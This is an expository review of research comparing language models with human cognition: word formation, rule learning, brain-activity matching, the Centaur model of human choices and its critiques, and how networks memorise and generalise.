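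The researchers made up 200 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and compared the nouns GPT-J preferred for them with the predictions of two older models of human learning. GPT-J is an open model from 2021 whose training text is public, and the researchers gave the older models the adjectives and nouns from that text.

The rule-based model compares pairs of words and extracts patterns, such as "after -tive, add -ity". It merges similar patterns into more general ones and scores each by how often it is right. For a new word, it applies the best-scoring rule that fits. The exemplar-based model stores every word instead of extracting rules. It adds up the new word's similarity to all the stored words that take "-ity" and to all those that take "-ness", and picks the ending with the larger total. Each model has two versions. One counts each distinct word once, and the other counts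 every occurrence, so common words weigh more.

All the versions agreed with GPT-J equally often on "-able" and "-ish" words. The table gives their agreement with GPT-J and with a group of 22 native English speakers on the two variable endings.

| | GPT-J, "-ive" | GPT-J, "-ous" | People, "-ive" | People, "-ous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, each word once | 66% | 66% | 72% | 56% |
| Rules, every occurrence | 66% | 61% | 68% | 52% |
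| Exemplars, each word once | 62% | 61% | 76% | 64% |
| Exemplars, every occurrence | 69% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J | | | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | | | 44% | 40% |

The exemplar model that counts every occurrence matched GPT-J best. The invented adjective "pepulative" shows why. The rule model applied its "-tive" rule and chose "pepulativity". GPT-J and the exemplar model both chose "pepulativeness", in line with one of the word's closest neighbours, "manipulative", whose noun appears in the training text 1,544 times as "manipulativeness" and 26 times as "manipulativity". The exemplar model's overall lead is modest. For "-ive" words it was not statistically significant against the rule model that counts every occurrence, and even the best model disagreed with GPT-J on about three words in ten, compared with about five for guessing.

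A second test bears on Pinker and Prince's idea of a rule alongside a memory. If a rule makes nouns like "selfishness" afresh each time, it shouldn't matter how often a particular noun appeared in training. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-J was more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones for every ending, including the most regular. This counts against a pure rule, but it doesn't exclude a system that applies a rule and also remembers its common results. It also doesn't mean that GPT-J keeps a list of words, since Rumelhart and McClelland's network also worked by similarity and stored only connection strengths.

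Unlike the choices of both language models, people's choices best fitted the exemplar model that counts each word once, as if they consulted a mental dictionary with one entry per word. GPT-4, though much larger than GPT-J, was further from people. In another comparison, people found rare words such as "precancellation" familiar because they recognised the parts, whereas GPT-J gave such words no advantage over rare words without recognisable parts. Janet Pierrehumbert, the senior author, suggests in the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'* that this weaker abstraction helps explain why models need so much more text than people do. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

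### What makes an object "wudsy"

GPT-J was using knowledge in its weights, whereas a study from Brown University tested rules that a model has to work out from its prompt. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025; published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in February 2026) used data from an earlier experiment with people. Participants saw small groups of objects that differed in size, colour and shape, guessed which ones were "wudsy", and then learned the correct answers. After about 25 groups they had usually worked out something close to the hidden rule. Of the 112 rules, 34, such as "blue or small, but not both", needed only "and", "or", "not" and "either but not both". The other 78, such as "the only blue object", involved comparing an object with the rest of its group.

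Language models received the objects as text. On the last quarter of the objects, people were right 93% of the time under the simpler rules, GPT-4 99%, and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, 97%. Under the comparison rules, people were right 79% of the time, GPT-4 74%, and Gemma 7B 78%.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. Its labels fitted the stated rule for 96% of objects under the simpler rules, which suggests that the stated rules had some bearing on the labels. But they were often roundabout. When the hidden rule was "a circle that isn't blue", GPT-4 gave the equivalent "green or yellow circle". For "the only blue object", it gave "small blue rectangle or triangle", which happened to fit most of the examples. It found an equivalent of the true rule in 44% of the simpler cases and in none of the comparison cases. A symbolic model, which starts with logical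 operators and uses probability to choose among combinations of them, found one in 82% and 23%. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may string simple conditions together instead of finding the neat rule. This remains unknown because participants in the earlier experiment gave only vague descriptions.

In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers, right and wrong, and tested it on new sequences of objects. It accounted for 85% of the variation in people's answers from object to object, more than the symbolic model, which had also been fitted to human data. When they trained Gemma on the correct answers instead, it became more accurate but accounted for only 58% of the variation. So the close match didn't come simply from learning the rules.

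The fourth experiment left 20 of the 112 rules out of the fine-tuning to test whether Gemma might just have absorbed people's habits on each rule. This was a reasonable concern because fine-tuning adjusted about 2% of Gemma's parameters, well over 100 million numbers. Gemma matched people on the 20 omitted rules as well as a version trained on all 112. Fine-tuning made almost no difference, however, on rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, an idea absent from the other rules. Gemma had therefore carried something over to new combinations of familiar parts, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could do only by implementing symbols.

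Loo and colleagues doubt that Gemma merely implements the symbolic model, because Gemma fits people better than that model does. They cannot say whether the difference lies in Gemma's logical operators or in how it chooses among possible rules. Their results don't contradict those of Hofmann and colleagues, because GPT-J drew on word frequencies built up in its weights over training, while Gemma tested hypotheses against a short list of examples in its prompt, with help from fine-tuning on human answers. A model can be unlike people in how it uses word frequencies and still be fairly close to them in how it tests hypotheses.

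### Is better than human still human-like?

In his June 2026 review, which includes the sentence-rating experiment described earlier, Lappin also cites sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car" as evidence that models and people process language differently. Here "holds" must agree with "man", even though "cabinet" comes between them. A 2022 study found that older models handled such sentences almost perfectly without "near the cabinet" but did worse than chance with it. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that people in these experiments get instructions, while the models got none. With two examples in the prompt, the smaller of two versions of Chinchilla did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost every type of sentence.

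Lappin again points to people's limited memory and takes the models' superiority as a sign of different processing. But more memory need not mean a different procedure. A person who can reread a long sentence makes fewer agreement errors than one who hears it once, but both use the same grammar. The difference that Hofmann and colleagues found supports Lappin's conclusion better, because it concerns what a learner generalises from, and extra memory would not remove it. Lappin's review doesn't discuss their study or that of Loo and colleagues.

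The review also covers an experiment in which people and five models, including Claude 4.5, told stories about the same sequences of film images. People scored 0.50 on a combined measure of coherence, and the models scored between 0.32 and 0.45. Human stories were also much harder to predict. As measured with Qwen3-VL, the next token was about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely options in the human stories, and among three or four in the models' stories. Some of that gap in predictability may come from fine-tuning on raters' preferences, so it is weak evidence about how the models represent a story.

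Lappin's evidence on reasoning is even weaker. Much of it comes from tests of BERT, a 2018 Google model, and of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. BERT did suspiciously well on logical inference even after training on meaningless sentences, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did worse on planning problems as the number of items grew. Current models are far stronger. The planning study also tested no people, so it cannot show a difference between models and humans.

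## Predicting human brain activity and choices, from 2008

People and models can reach similar answers by different procedures, so some researchers compare a network's activations with recordings of human brain activity. A layer of a large language model has thousands of activations for each token, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Nobody knows which activation should correspond to which voxel, so most researchers use one of two methods that don't require knowing this.

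### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed comparing the relations among items instead of the individual units. Suppose a person in a scanner sees a dog, a cat and a car, and four voxels respond with strengths of (5, 4, 1, 2) to the dog, (4, 5, 2, 1) to the cat and (2, 4, 1, 5) to the car. The dissimilarity of two items is

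*D* = 1 − *r*

where *r* is the correlation between their two patterns. *D* is 0 if the patterns rise and fall together, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposites. Each pattern here has an average of 3. Subtracting it leaves (2, 1, −2, −1) for the dog and (1, 2, −1, −2) for the cat. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 8, and dividing by 10, the sum of the squares in either list, gives *r* = 0.8. So the dog and the cat have a dissimilarity of 0.2. The table compares the brain's three dissimilarities with those of an imaginary network, and with a measure that only counts the share of letters in which two words differ.

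| Pair | Brain | Network | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.33 |

The last step is to correlate the columns, usually by rank. The network's column ranks the pairs in the same order as the brain's, so their correlation is 1. The spelling column puts "cat" and "car" closest, and its correlation with the brain's is −0.87. Because the method uses only the table, researchers don't need to match voxels with activations. They can also fill a column from behaviour, such as how often people confuse two items, as the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge explains. Three pairs are weak evidence, because a random ordering would match the brain's one time in six. Real studies use more items, and *n* items give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

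The second method, the encoding model, predicts the recording itself. For each voxel or electrode, researchers fit an equation

predicted signal = *w*₀ + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

where the *a*'s are the network's activations for a word and the *w*'s are numbers chosen to fit the recording. They fit the equation on part of the recording, use it to predict the rest, and report the correlation between the predicted and actual signals. The fit can give most activations almost no weight. A good score therefore shows that the activations contain, somewhere, information that helps predict the signal, but the network may make little use of that information.

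In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues used this approach to show that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the responses of nerve cells in monkeys' higher visual cortex. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that language models could similarly predict activity in human language areas, and argued that the brain's language system also works by prediction. Researchers began to call a good match between a model and the brain "brain alignment".

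### A podcast and 48 layers

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, tested whether the order of a model's layers corresponds to the order of events in the brain. Nine people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Such electrodes track the timing of brain activity far more precisely than fMRI does.

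The researchers gave the same words to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 48 layers, and compressed each layer's activations for each word to 50 numbers. They fitted a separate encoding model for each electrode, layer and time point, with 161 time points running from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. They tested each of the 7,728 models per electrode on words left out of the fitting.

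In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, a classic language region, the middle layers predicted the signal best. Early layers fitted best close to the start of the word, and later layers fitted best later. The correlation between a layer's number and the time of its best fit was 0.85 there, and 0.92 and 0.93 in two regions of the temporal lobe. In one of these, the temporal pole, the time of best fit moved from about 100 milliseconds before the word for the first layer to about 400 milliseconds after it for the last. The layers followed no such order in a region close to the hearing areas. Llama 2, a newer open model from Meta, gave similar results.

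Goldstein and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that early layers represent the previous word, late layers the current one, and middle layers a blend. The real layers showed a stronger order in time than 10,000 sets of artificial layers made by blending the first and last. Hand-built descriptions of each word's sounds, parts, grammar and meaning predicted brain activity less well and did not show the same order, although the researchers acknowledge that other versions might do better.

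The 0.85 figure describes the order of the layers, not how accurately they predict the brain. The 48 layers are also not independent pieces of evidence, because each changes the activations only a little. Goldstein and colleagues still see signs of shared computation, but point out that the network carries out its steps across layers, while a patch of cortex seems to carry them out over time. In Marr's terms, the two could share an algorithm but certainly differ in implementation.

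### How much a good match proves

Whether such a match is evidence of a shared mechanism depends on how often it would occur without one. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the match = odds before × *P*(match | shared mechanism) / *P*(match | no shared mechanism)

If a network with a quite different mechanism would match nearly as well, the fraction is close to 1 and we learn almost nothing from the match.

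A language model may predict brain activity well without representing language as people do. *When word order matters* (James Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) cites studies in which transformers with random, untrained weights also predicted brain activity well. It also cites an analysis in which most of what transformers explained could be attributed to two simpler features, fixed vectors for single words and the word rate, which is the number of words that arrive during each scan. When a speaker talks faster, language areas probably have more to do, and the model's activations, summed over each scan, change too. An encoding model can therefore track the pace of speech without using its meaning.

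Their own experiment removed shared vocabulary as another easy source of agreement. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups, each made up of a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and variations on it. Some variations swapped roles, so nearly the same words described a different event. Thirty people read every sentence four times during fMRI, and the researchers compared how much the sentences differed from one another in brain activity with how much they differed in the models.

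Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, every model matched the brain to some degree, but transformers did no better than a baseline that averages word vectors and so ignores word order. On the 918 pairs within the same group, the baseline's correlation with activity in the language areas was −0.20, the average for five transformers was −0.05, and a hybrid model reached 0.07. The hybrid first identifies who did what to whom and then keeps a separate vector for each role, which is the same idea as Smolensky's scheme for John and the girl.

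The result supports the claim that the brain's response to a sentence depends on roles, and that transformers' vectors for whole sentences reflect roles too weakly. But a correlation of 0.07 is small. People's ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain data on the same pairs, so it isn't clear what the brain data measured. In a comment published with *When word order matters*, a reviewer wrote that a model could also match the brain because of sentence length or spelling. The researchers controlled for length, and the ranking of the models stayed the same when they also controlled for activity in the visual cortex.

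The experiment also does not show that language models miss who did what to whom, since the hybrid model relies on GPT-4 to identify those roles. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar two sentences were, its ratings of the difficult pairs correlated with people's at 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the hybrid model and 0.64 for the transformers' vectors. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers contain the information and doubt only that they combine it as the brain does.

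The method can also mislead. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have drawn wrong conclusions about mechanism from similar tables of dissimilarities. If the dog and the cat are photographed on grass and the car on a road, a system that detects fur and a system that detects grass will both group the dog with the cat, and their tables could be identical. Photographs of a dog on a road and a car on grass would distinguish the two systems, so the choice of items matters as much as the score.

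### Switching off the brain-like heads

Another way to test a match is to remove the part of the network that produces it. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did this with 17 language models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The task was to complete a row of symbols, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Human participants had done it with icons while researchers tracked their eyes and recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical signal at the scalp. The models received words or symbols.

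The researchers ranked every attention head in three ways. The first ranking used representational similarity analysis on the eight kinds of pattern to compare each head's output with the frontal EEG signal. The second measured how strongly a head represented the abstract pattern, regardless of whether the row used English words, German words or symbols. The third measured each head's influence on the answer. The researchers scrambled a prompt to remove its pattern, copied in one head's output from an intact prompt, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then switched heads off in the order of each ranking and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

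| Heads switched off first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Most influence on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Clearest abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Closest match to EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The first row leads partly because the researchers chose those heads for their effect on the answer. Comparing the brain-like heads with random heads is fairer, and removing the brain-like heads did more harm than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models. But within a model, a head's EEG score was almost unrelated to its influence on the answer, with an average correlation of 0.02.

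Attention heads can resemble people without being especially important to a model's accuracy. One group of heads attended most to the symbol that appeared only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, and people tended to look at the same places. Both might simply prefer certain positions in a row, so the researchers removed those general preferences before comparing them. Some agreement remained in all 17 models, with an average correlation of 0.37. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the model they studied first, switching off 800 of these heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while switching off 800 random heads usually took it below 50%. People may have had a good reason to look at the single symbol, because it is also the answer in five of the eight patterns.

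Pinier and colleagues draw a limited conclusion, partly because their brain data came from one group average with 28 pairs of patterns. The signal also combined many glances at the row, so it may reflect looking and attention more than working out the answer. If so, it should match heads that read the row rather than heads that solve the problem. A head can also seem unimportant when it is removed because other heads then do the same work.

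In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Merlin and Toneva fine-tuned language models, including one based on BERT, to match brain recordings less well, and compared them with versions fine-tuned to keep the match. The two BERT versions were about equally good at modelling language, but Pinier and colleagues report that losing brain alignment made models worse at other tasks. Unlike the experiment on heads, this suggests that something in the matching activations is useful. The two results don't contradict each other, because retraining a whole network is a different intervention from switching off the heads that best match one signal.

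### Centaur

Other researchers predict what people choose. In the largest attempt, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain English. The resulting collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. A typical transcript describes the task, such as choosing between two slot machines, then lists which machine the person picked in each round and how many points they received.

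They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts and named the result Centaur. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They counted errors only on the tokens for people's choices, so the model learned to predict those choices rather than to repeat the instructions.

The table gives the average error, measured as −log *p*, which language models also minimise in training, so lower is better. The last column gives the error of models that psychologists had built for each kind of task.

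| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

An error of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. For new participants, it beat those models in all but one experiment. The other three tests went beyond the training data. One changed an experiment's story by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. The other two used a gambling game with exactly three options and a logical reasoning task, and Psych-101 contained no experiments of either kind.

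Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In a game with two slot machines, it scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. In the spaceship game, some people plan using what they know about where each ship goes, and others mostly repeat choices that were rewarded. The simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two. In another test, Centaur predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time and an artificial player's only 35% of the time. People had been similarly accurate. Centaur's activations also predicted fMRI recordings of people playing the spaceship game with new stories better than Llama's did, although no one had trained Centaur on brain data.

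The team's claim about Centaur became more modest before publication. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment by Pirolli and others, the 2024 preprint described Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, while the *Nature* paper uses the phrase "unified model of cognition" only in its conclusion. The comment argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition, towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

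### Taking the task away

Centaur was given a participant's earlier choices whenever it predicted the next one, and people's choices follow predictable patterns. If someone in a two-choice game presses the same key as last time in 80% of rounds, a predictor that uses only this pattern has an average error of 0.50, lower than the 0.56 that the psychologists' models averaged over their various tasks. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models when they removed the task from its input, and it did worse than those models on some tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

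In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026; first published online in December 2025) changed the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each round. In another they deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed. In the last they replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever came before or after.

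Centaur did significantly worse in all of these conditions than with the original text, so it was using the context. But it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks with no instructions or the false ones, and on two tasks with only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The result with only the keys is the strongest evidence for this. The order to output J is harder to interpret because the rest of the transcript still showed a participant playing the game normally and pressing keys other than J. Centaur was trained to predict the participant, and a good predictor would use the evidence that this participant was ignoring the order. Liu and Ding did not give people the altered texts, so there is no human result to compare. The regularities in people's key presses are also facts about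 people, even if they reveal little about how people solve the task.

Live Science asked the Centaur team about the criticism but had received no reply when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but "shift the burden of proof". Liu and Ding agree that the approach may still be sound and want researchers to test such models with more unusual examples.

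Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, challenge the inference from prediction to mechanism. They gave other language models a description of the structure of the spaceship game, without fine-tuning them on the game. These models came close to Centaur's fit with people's choices, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without such fine-tuning could also match the fMRI data well. Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to explain a system's output by the theory that explains the same output in people. They add that Centaur's fit is unsurprising because Centaur was trained for it. This is fair for new participants in the same experiments, but less so for the logic questions.

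### What would show a shared mechanism

Success on new tasks is better evidence than success on new participants, but only if a shortcut would fail on those tasks. The three-option game is a weak test because people may repeat their choices in it, as they do in other games, so a predictor that relies on repetition could also do well. A stronger test would use a task in which planning and repetition lead to different choices, and check whether Centaur switches from one to the other when people do.

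Errors and limits also help show whether a model works as people do, especially those that training didn't directly reward. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times and found both considerably different from people's, according to the university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it. Both findings can be true, because a model's uncertainty can show which decisions are hard for people even if the model doesn't decide as they do. A transformer can look back at everything in its prompt, so it would have to learn human memory limits from training on human mistakes.

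The most direct test of whether a model and the brain share a mechanism is to make the same change to both and see whether it has the same effect. Switching off attention heads alone shows what the model depends on, but nothing about the brain. Sripada's long rule in the Stroop task is a small example of a change that could be tested on both, because a heavier mental load should harm people in the same selective way. Similarly, if a group of heads corresponds to a brain region, removing those heads should produce the kinds of errors that people make after damage to that region.

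A model that predicts people's choices well can be useful to psychologists even if its mechanism is nothing like ours. Binz and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people chose between two products based on ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to describe the participants' strategy. Its description was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. A model built on this rule fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study, scoring 181.7 on a measure where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, which showed that the rule missed some predictable patterns in people's choices.

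The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, the person had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but a more reliable expert's approval. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new model scored 71.7, which matches Centaur's accuracy on this experiment, and a psychologist can read it and test it on people. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes later work that repeats this kind of refinement until a readable model is nearly as accurate as Centaur.

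## How one network both memorises and generalises, from 2017

A network that has memorised its training examples may not have learned anything that applies to new ones. Textbooks therefore advised developers to choose a model too simple to memorise its data, or to constrain it so that it could not. Developers of neural networks often ignored this advice and used more weights than training examples, yet their networks did well on new examples.

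Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much such networks could memorise in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017). They took CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories such as cats and ships, and replaced every label with a random one. The new labels had nothing to do with the pictures, so a network could get them right only by memorising them. They then trained standard networks without adjusting any settings. The table gives the results for Inception, an image-recognition network with about 1.6 million weights.

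| Labels in training | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

Guessing would also get 10%. A version of Inception learned 95% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories.

This was awkward for the standard theory, which judges a family of models by this very ability. One common measure, Rademacher complexity, gives each of *n* training examples a random label *σ* of +1 or −1 and takes the best match that any model *h* in the family can reach:

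complexity = average over random labels of the largest (1/*n*) Σ *σ*ᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ)

The value is near 0 if no model can fit random labels and 1 if some model always can. A small value guarantees that accuracy on new examples will be close to training accuracy. For networks like Inception the value is about 1, so the theory guarantees nothing, although the network did well with the real labels. One possible explanation was that such networks could in effect reach only simple solutions, however many weights they had. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment is evidence against this, because a network limited to simple solutions would have failed to fit the random labels.

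Constraints during training did not explain the success either. With random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, Inception classified 89% of new images correctly, only three percentage points more than without them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that gradient descent favours simple solutions, but they could show this only for linear models.

### Why rare cases need memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that good performance often depends on memorising. Feldman defined how far a learner memorises an example's label as

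memorisation = *P*(right label after training with the example) − *P*(right label after training without it)

If networks label a photograph correctly 95% of the time when they trained on it and 20% of the time when they did not, the photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. A typical photograph of a robin scores near 0, because networks can learn to label it correctly from other photographs of robins.

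Pictures of birds fall into many small groups, such as one species seen from below. In real data a few groups are common and a great many appear only once. The only picture of a group may come from an uncommon group that will appear again, or it may be an oddity that never will, and one example is not enough to determine which. A network that ignores all such pictures fails on every uncommon group, so it does better to memorise them all, including the useless ones.

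Feldman calculated how much not memorising raises a learner's error rate when group frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error rate on new examples. Fitting none of them adds about 8 percentage points, or about 7 if the learner guesses among ten labels and is sometimes right. Even the best possible learner would be wrong about 15% of the time.

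To test the idea on real images, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. They gave each image a memorisation score by comparing the networks that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Removing these from training lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The gap is small, though under the theory many memorised images should be useless. Better evidence came from 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image clearly improved the networks' answers on one test image. The two images usually looked similar. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare cases also help with new combinations.

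The English past tense also mixes rules and exceptions, since "jumped" follows a rule and "went" has to be remembered. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed a task in which most labels follow a rule, the rest are random, and the learner cannot tell which are which. A single learner with spare capacity can learn the rule and also memorise the random labels. In simple models with fixed representations, penalising large weights could improve learning of the rule but worsen memory for the random labels. Deeper networks, which learn their own representations, largely avoided this conflict in a test on images. Pinker and Prince had divided the two jobs between a rule and a memory. The analysis shows that a single network can do both, but not that people use one.

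### Memorisation in bits

Researchers cannot tell from a correct answer alone whether a model memorised it or worked it out. A language model that gives all 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have calculated them or seen them in training. Information theory lets researchers measure memorisation more finely. A model that gives a string the probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, which is the training error with logarithms to base 2, so better predictions give shorter codes. If researchers know the shortest code possible from knowledge of the language alone, they can attribute any further saving to memorisation.

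Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, built an artificial language for which they could calculate this. It has 60 tokens in six categories of ten (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every sentence contains one token from each of A to E, in that order, and a U token at the start or end.

- A model that has learned nothing gives each of the six tokens a probability of 1/60, so a sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.
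- A model that knows the grammar perfectly needs 1 bit for the position of U and log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits for each token, or 20.93 bits in total.

The grammar can therefore save 14.51 bits. If a model saves more than this on its training sentences, it must have stored information about those particular sentences. Storing exactly which sentences were in the training data would save only one more bit per sentence on average, because the data contained half of the two million possible sentences.

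The researchers trained three small transformers for a million steps and tracked the code length of training sentences and of sentences with combinations of A to E that the models had never seen. At first both code lengths fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three models, so the models were generalising before they memorised much. The smallest model stayed there. In the other two, training sentences later dropped below 20.93 bits while new sentences rose above it. The largest model eventually gave almost every training sentence a higher probability than a new one.

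Another experiment tracked how the network represented categories during training. In a simpler language, M tokens always came before N tokens and P tokens before Q tokens. The researchers averaged the network's representations of the M tokens and of the P tokens, then fed the network points on the line between the two averages, which corresponded to no actual token. After 300 training steps, the largest model predicted N near the M average and Q near the P average. Much later, it no longer predicted N even at the M average, although it mostly still did for the actual M tokens. Long training had turned each category from a region into a set of separate points. The earlier regions around an average were close to the prototype account of human concepts, but the network lost them through overtraining.

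### How much a weight can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity by training GPT-style transformers on random data, which has nothing to generalise. Each sequence was 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model can encode the sequences in fewer bits, the bits saved must therefore be memorised. They trained models on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total saving stopped growing. A model with 6.9 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Across the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32 binary digits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

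At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. The model cannot have memorised most of that text, but it has ample room for particular books, and researchers have recovered some books from language models.

Later measurements came out lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, May 2026) applied the method to transformers that learned random labels, and found 0.785 bits per weight. These models had only about 6,000 to 21,000 weights, and their training used a strong penalty on large weights and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Both tend to discourage memorisation. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found 0.5 to 1 bit for random strings of zeros and ones,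 some of which appeared far more often than others. Repetition also affects the result. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work in which transformers held 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. All these figures measure what a particular training procedure stores in the weights, not a fixed limit of the network.

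Nguyen and colleagues also found that networks get better at memorising. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the strings with new random ones. The networks learned the new set faster than the first, and the largest one-layer model memorised some 100-digit strings after a single presentation. By the end of training the networks had forgotten the first set, as McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its sums. McClelland and colleagues thought that rapid learning of particulars needed a separate store. These networks learned some strings rapidly in their weights, without a separate store, but they still forgot earlier ones.

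### Which comes first

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text, where a model can also save bits by learning the language. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, so the researchers used a larger model trained on much more text as a reference. If the reference needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the smaller model needs 150, the smaller model has memorised 50 bits. On small sets of text, models memorised heavily. Their predictions of new text began to improve only once the training set exceeded their capacity, and they then memorised less. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages share.

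That seems to put memorising first, whereas the models of Wang and colleagues generalised first. But Morris and colleagues mainly compared finished models trained on different amounts of text, while Wang and colleagues followed each model through training on one set of sentences. The results for finished models are fairly consistent across the two studies. The training sentences contained 50,000 of the 100,000 possible combinations of A to E, and listing them takes about 100,000 bits. The smallest model had roughly 2,000 weights, so at 3.6 bits each it could hold only about 7,000 bits, and it never clearly memorised. The middle one, with about 29,000 weights, had just enough room and memorised to some extent. The largest had room for over 700,000 bits and memorised the most.

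Whether a network memorises before it generalises may depend on which it can do faster. Song and Ye trained transformers on half of all possible problems in modular division, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. For each model size, they measured how long a model took to solve the other half, and how long it took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small models generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise the problems. Both times fell as models grew, but the time for memorising fell more steeply. Beyond a certain size, models memorised the training problems first and solved new ones only later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Across ten versions of the task, the size at which grokking began closely tracked the size at which the two times were equal, though it was typically about a third smaller.

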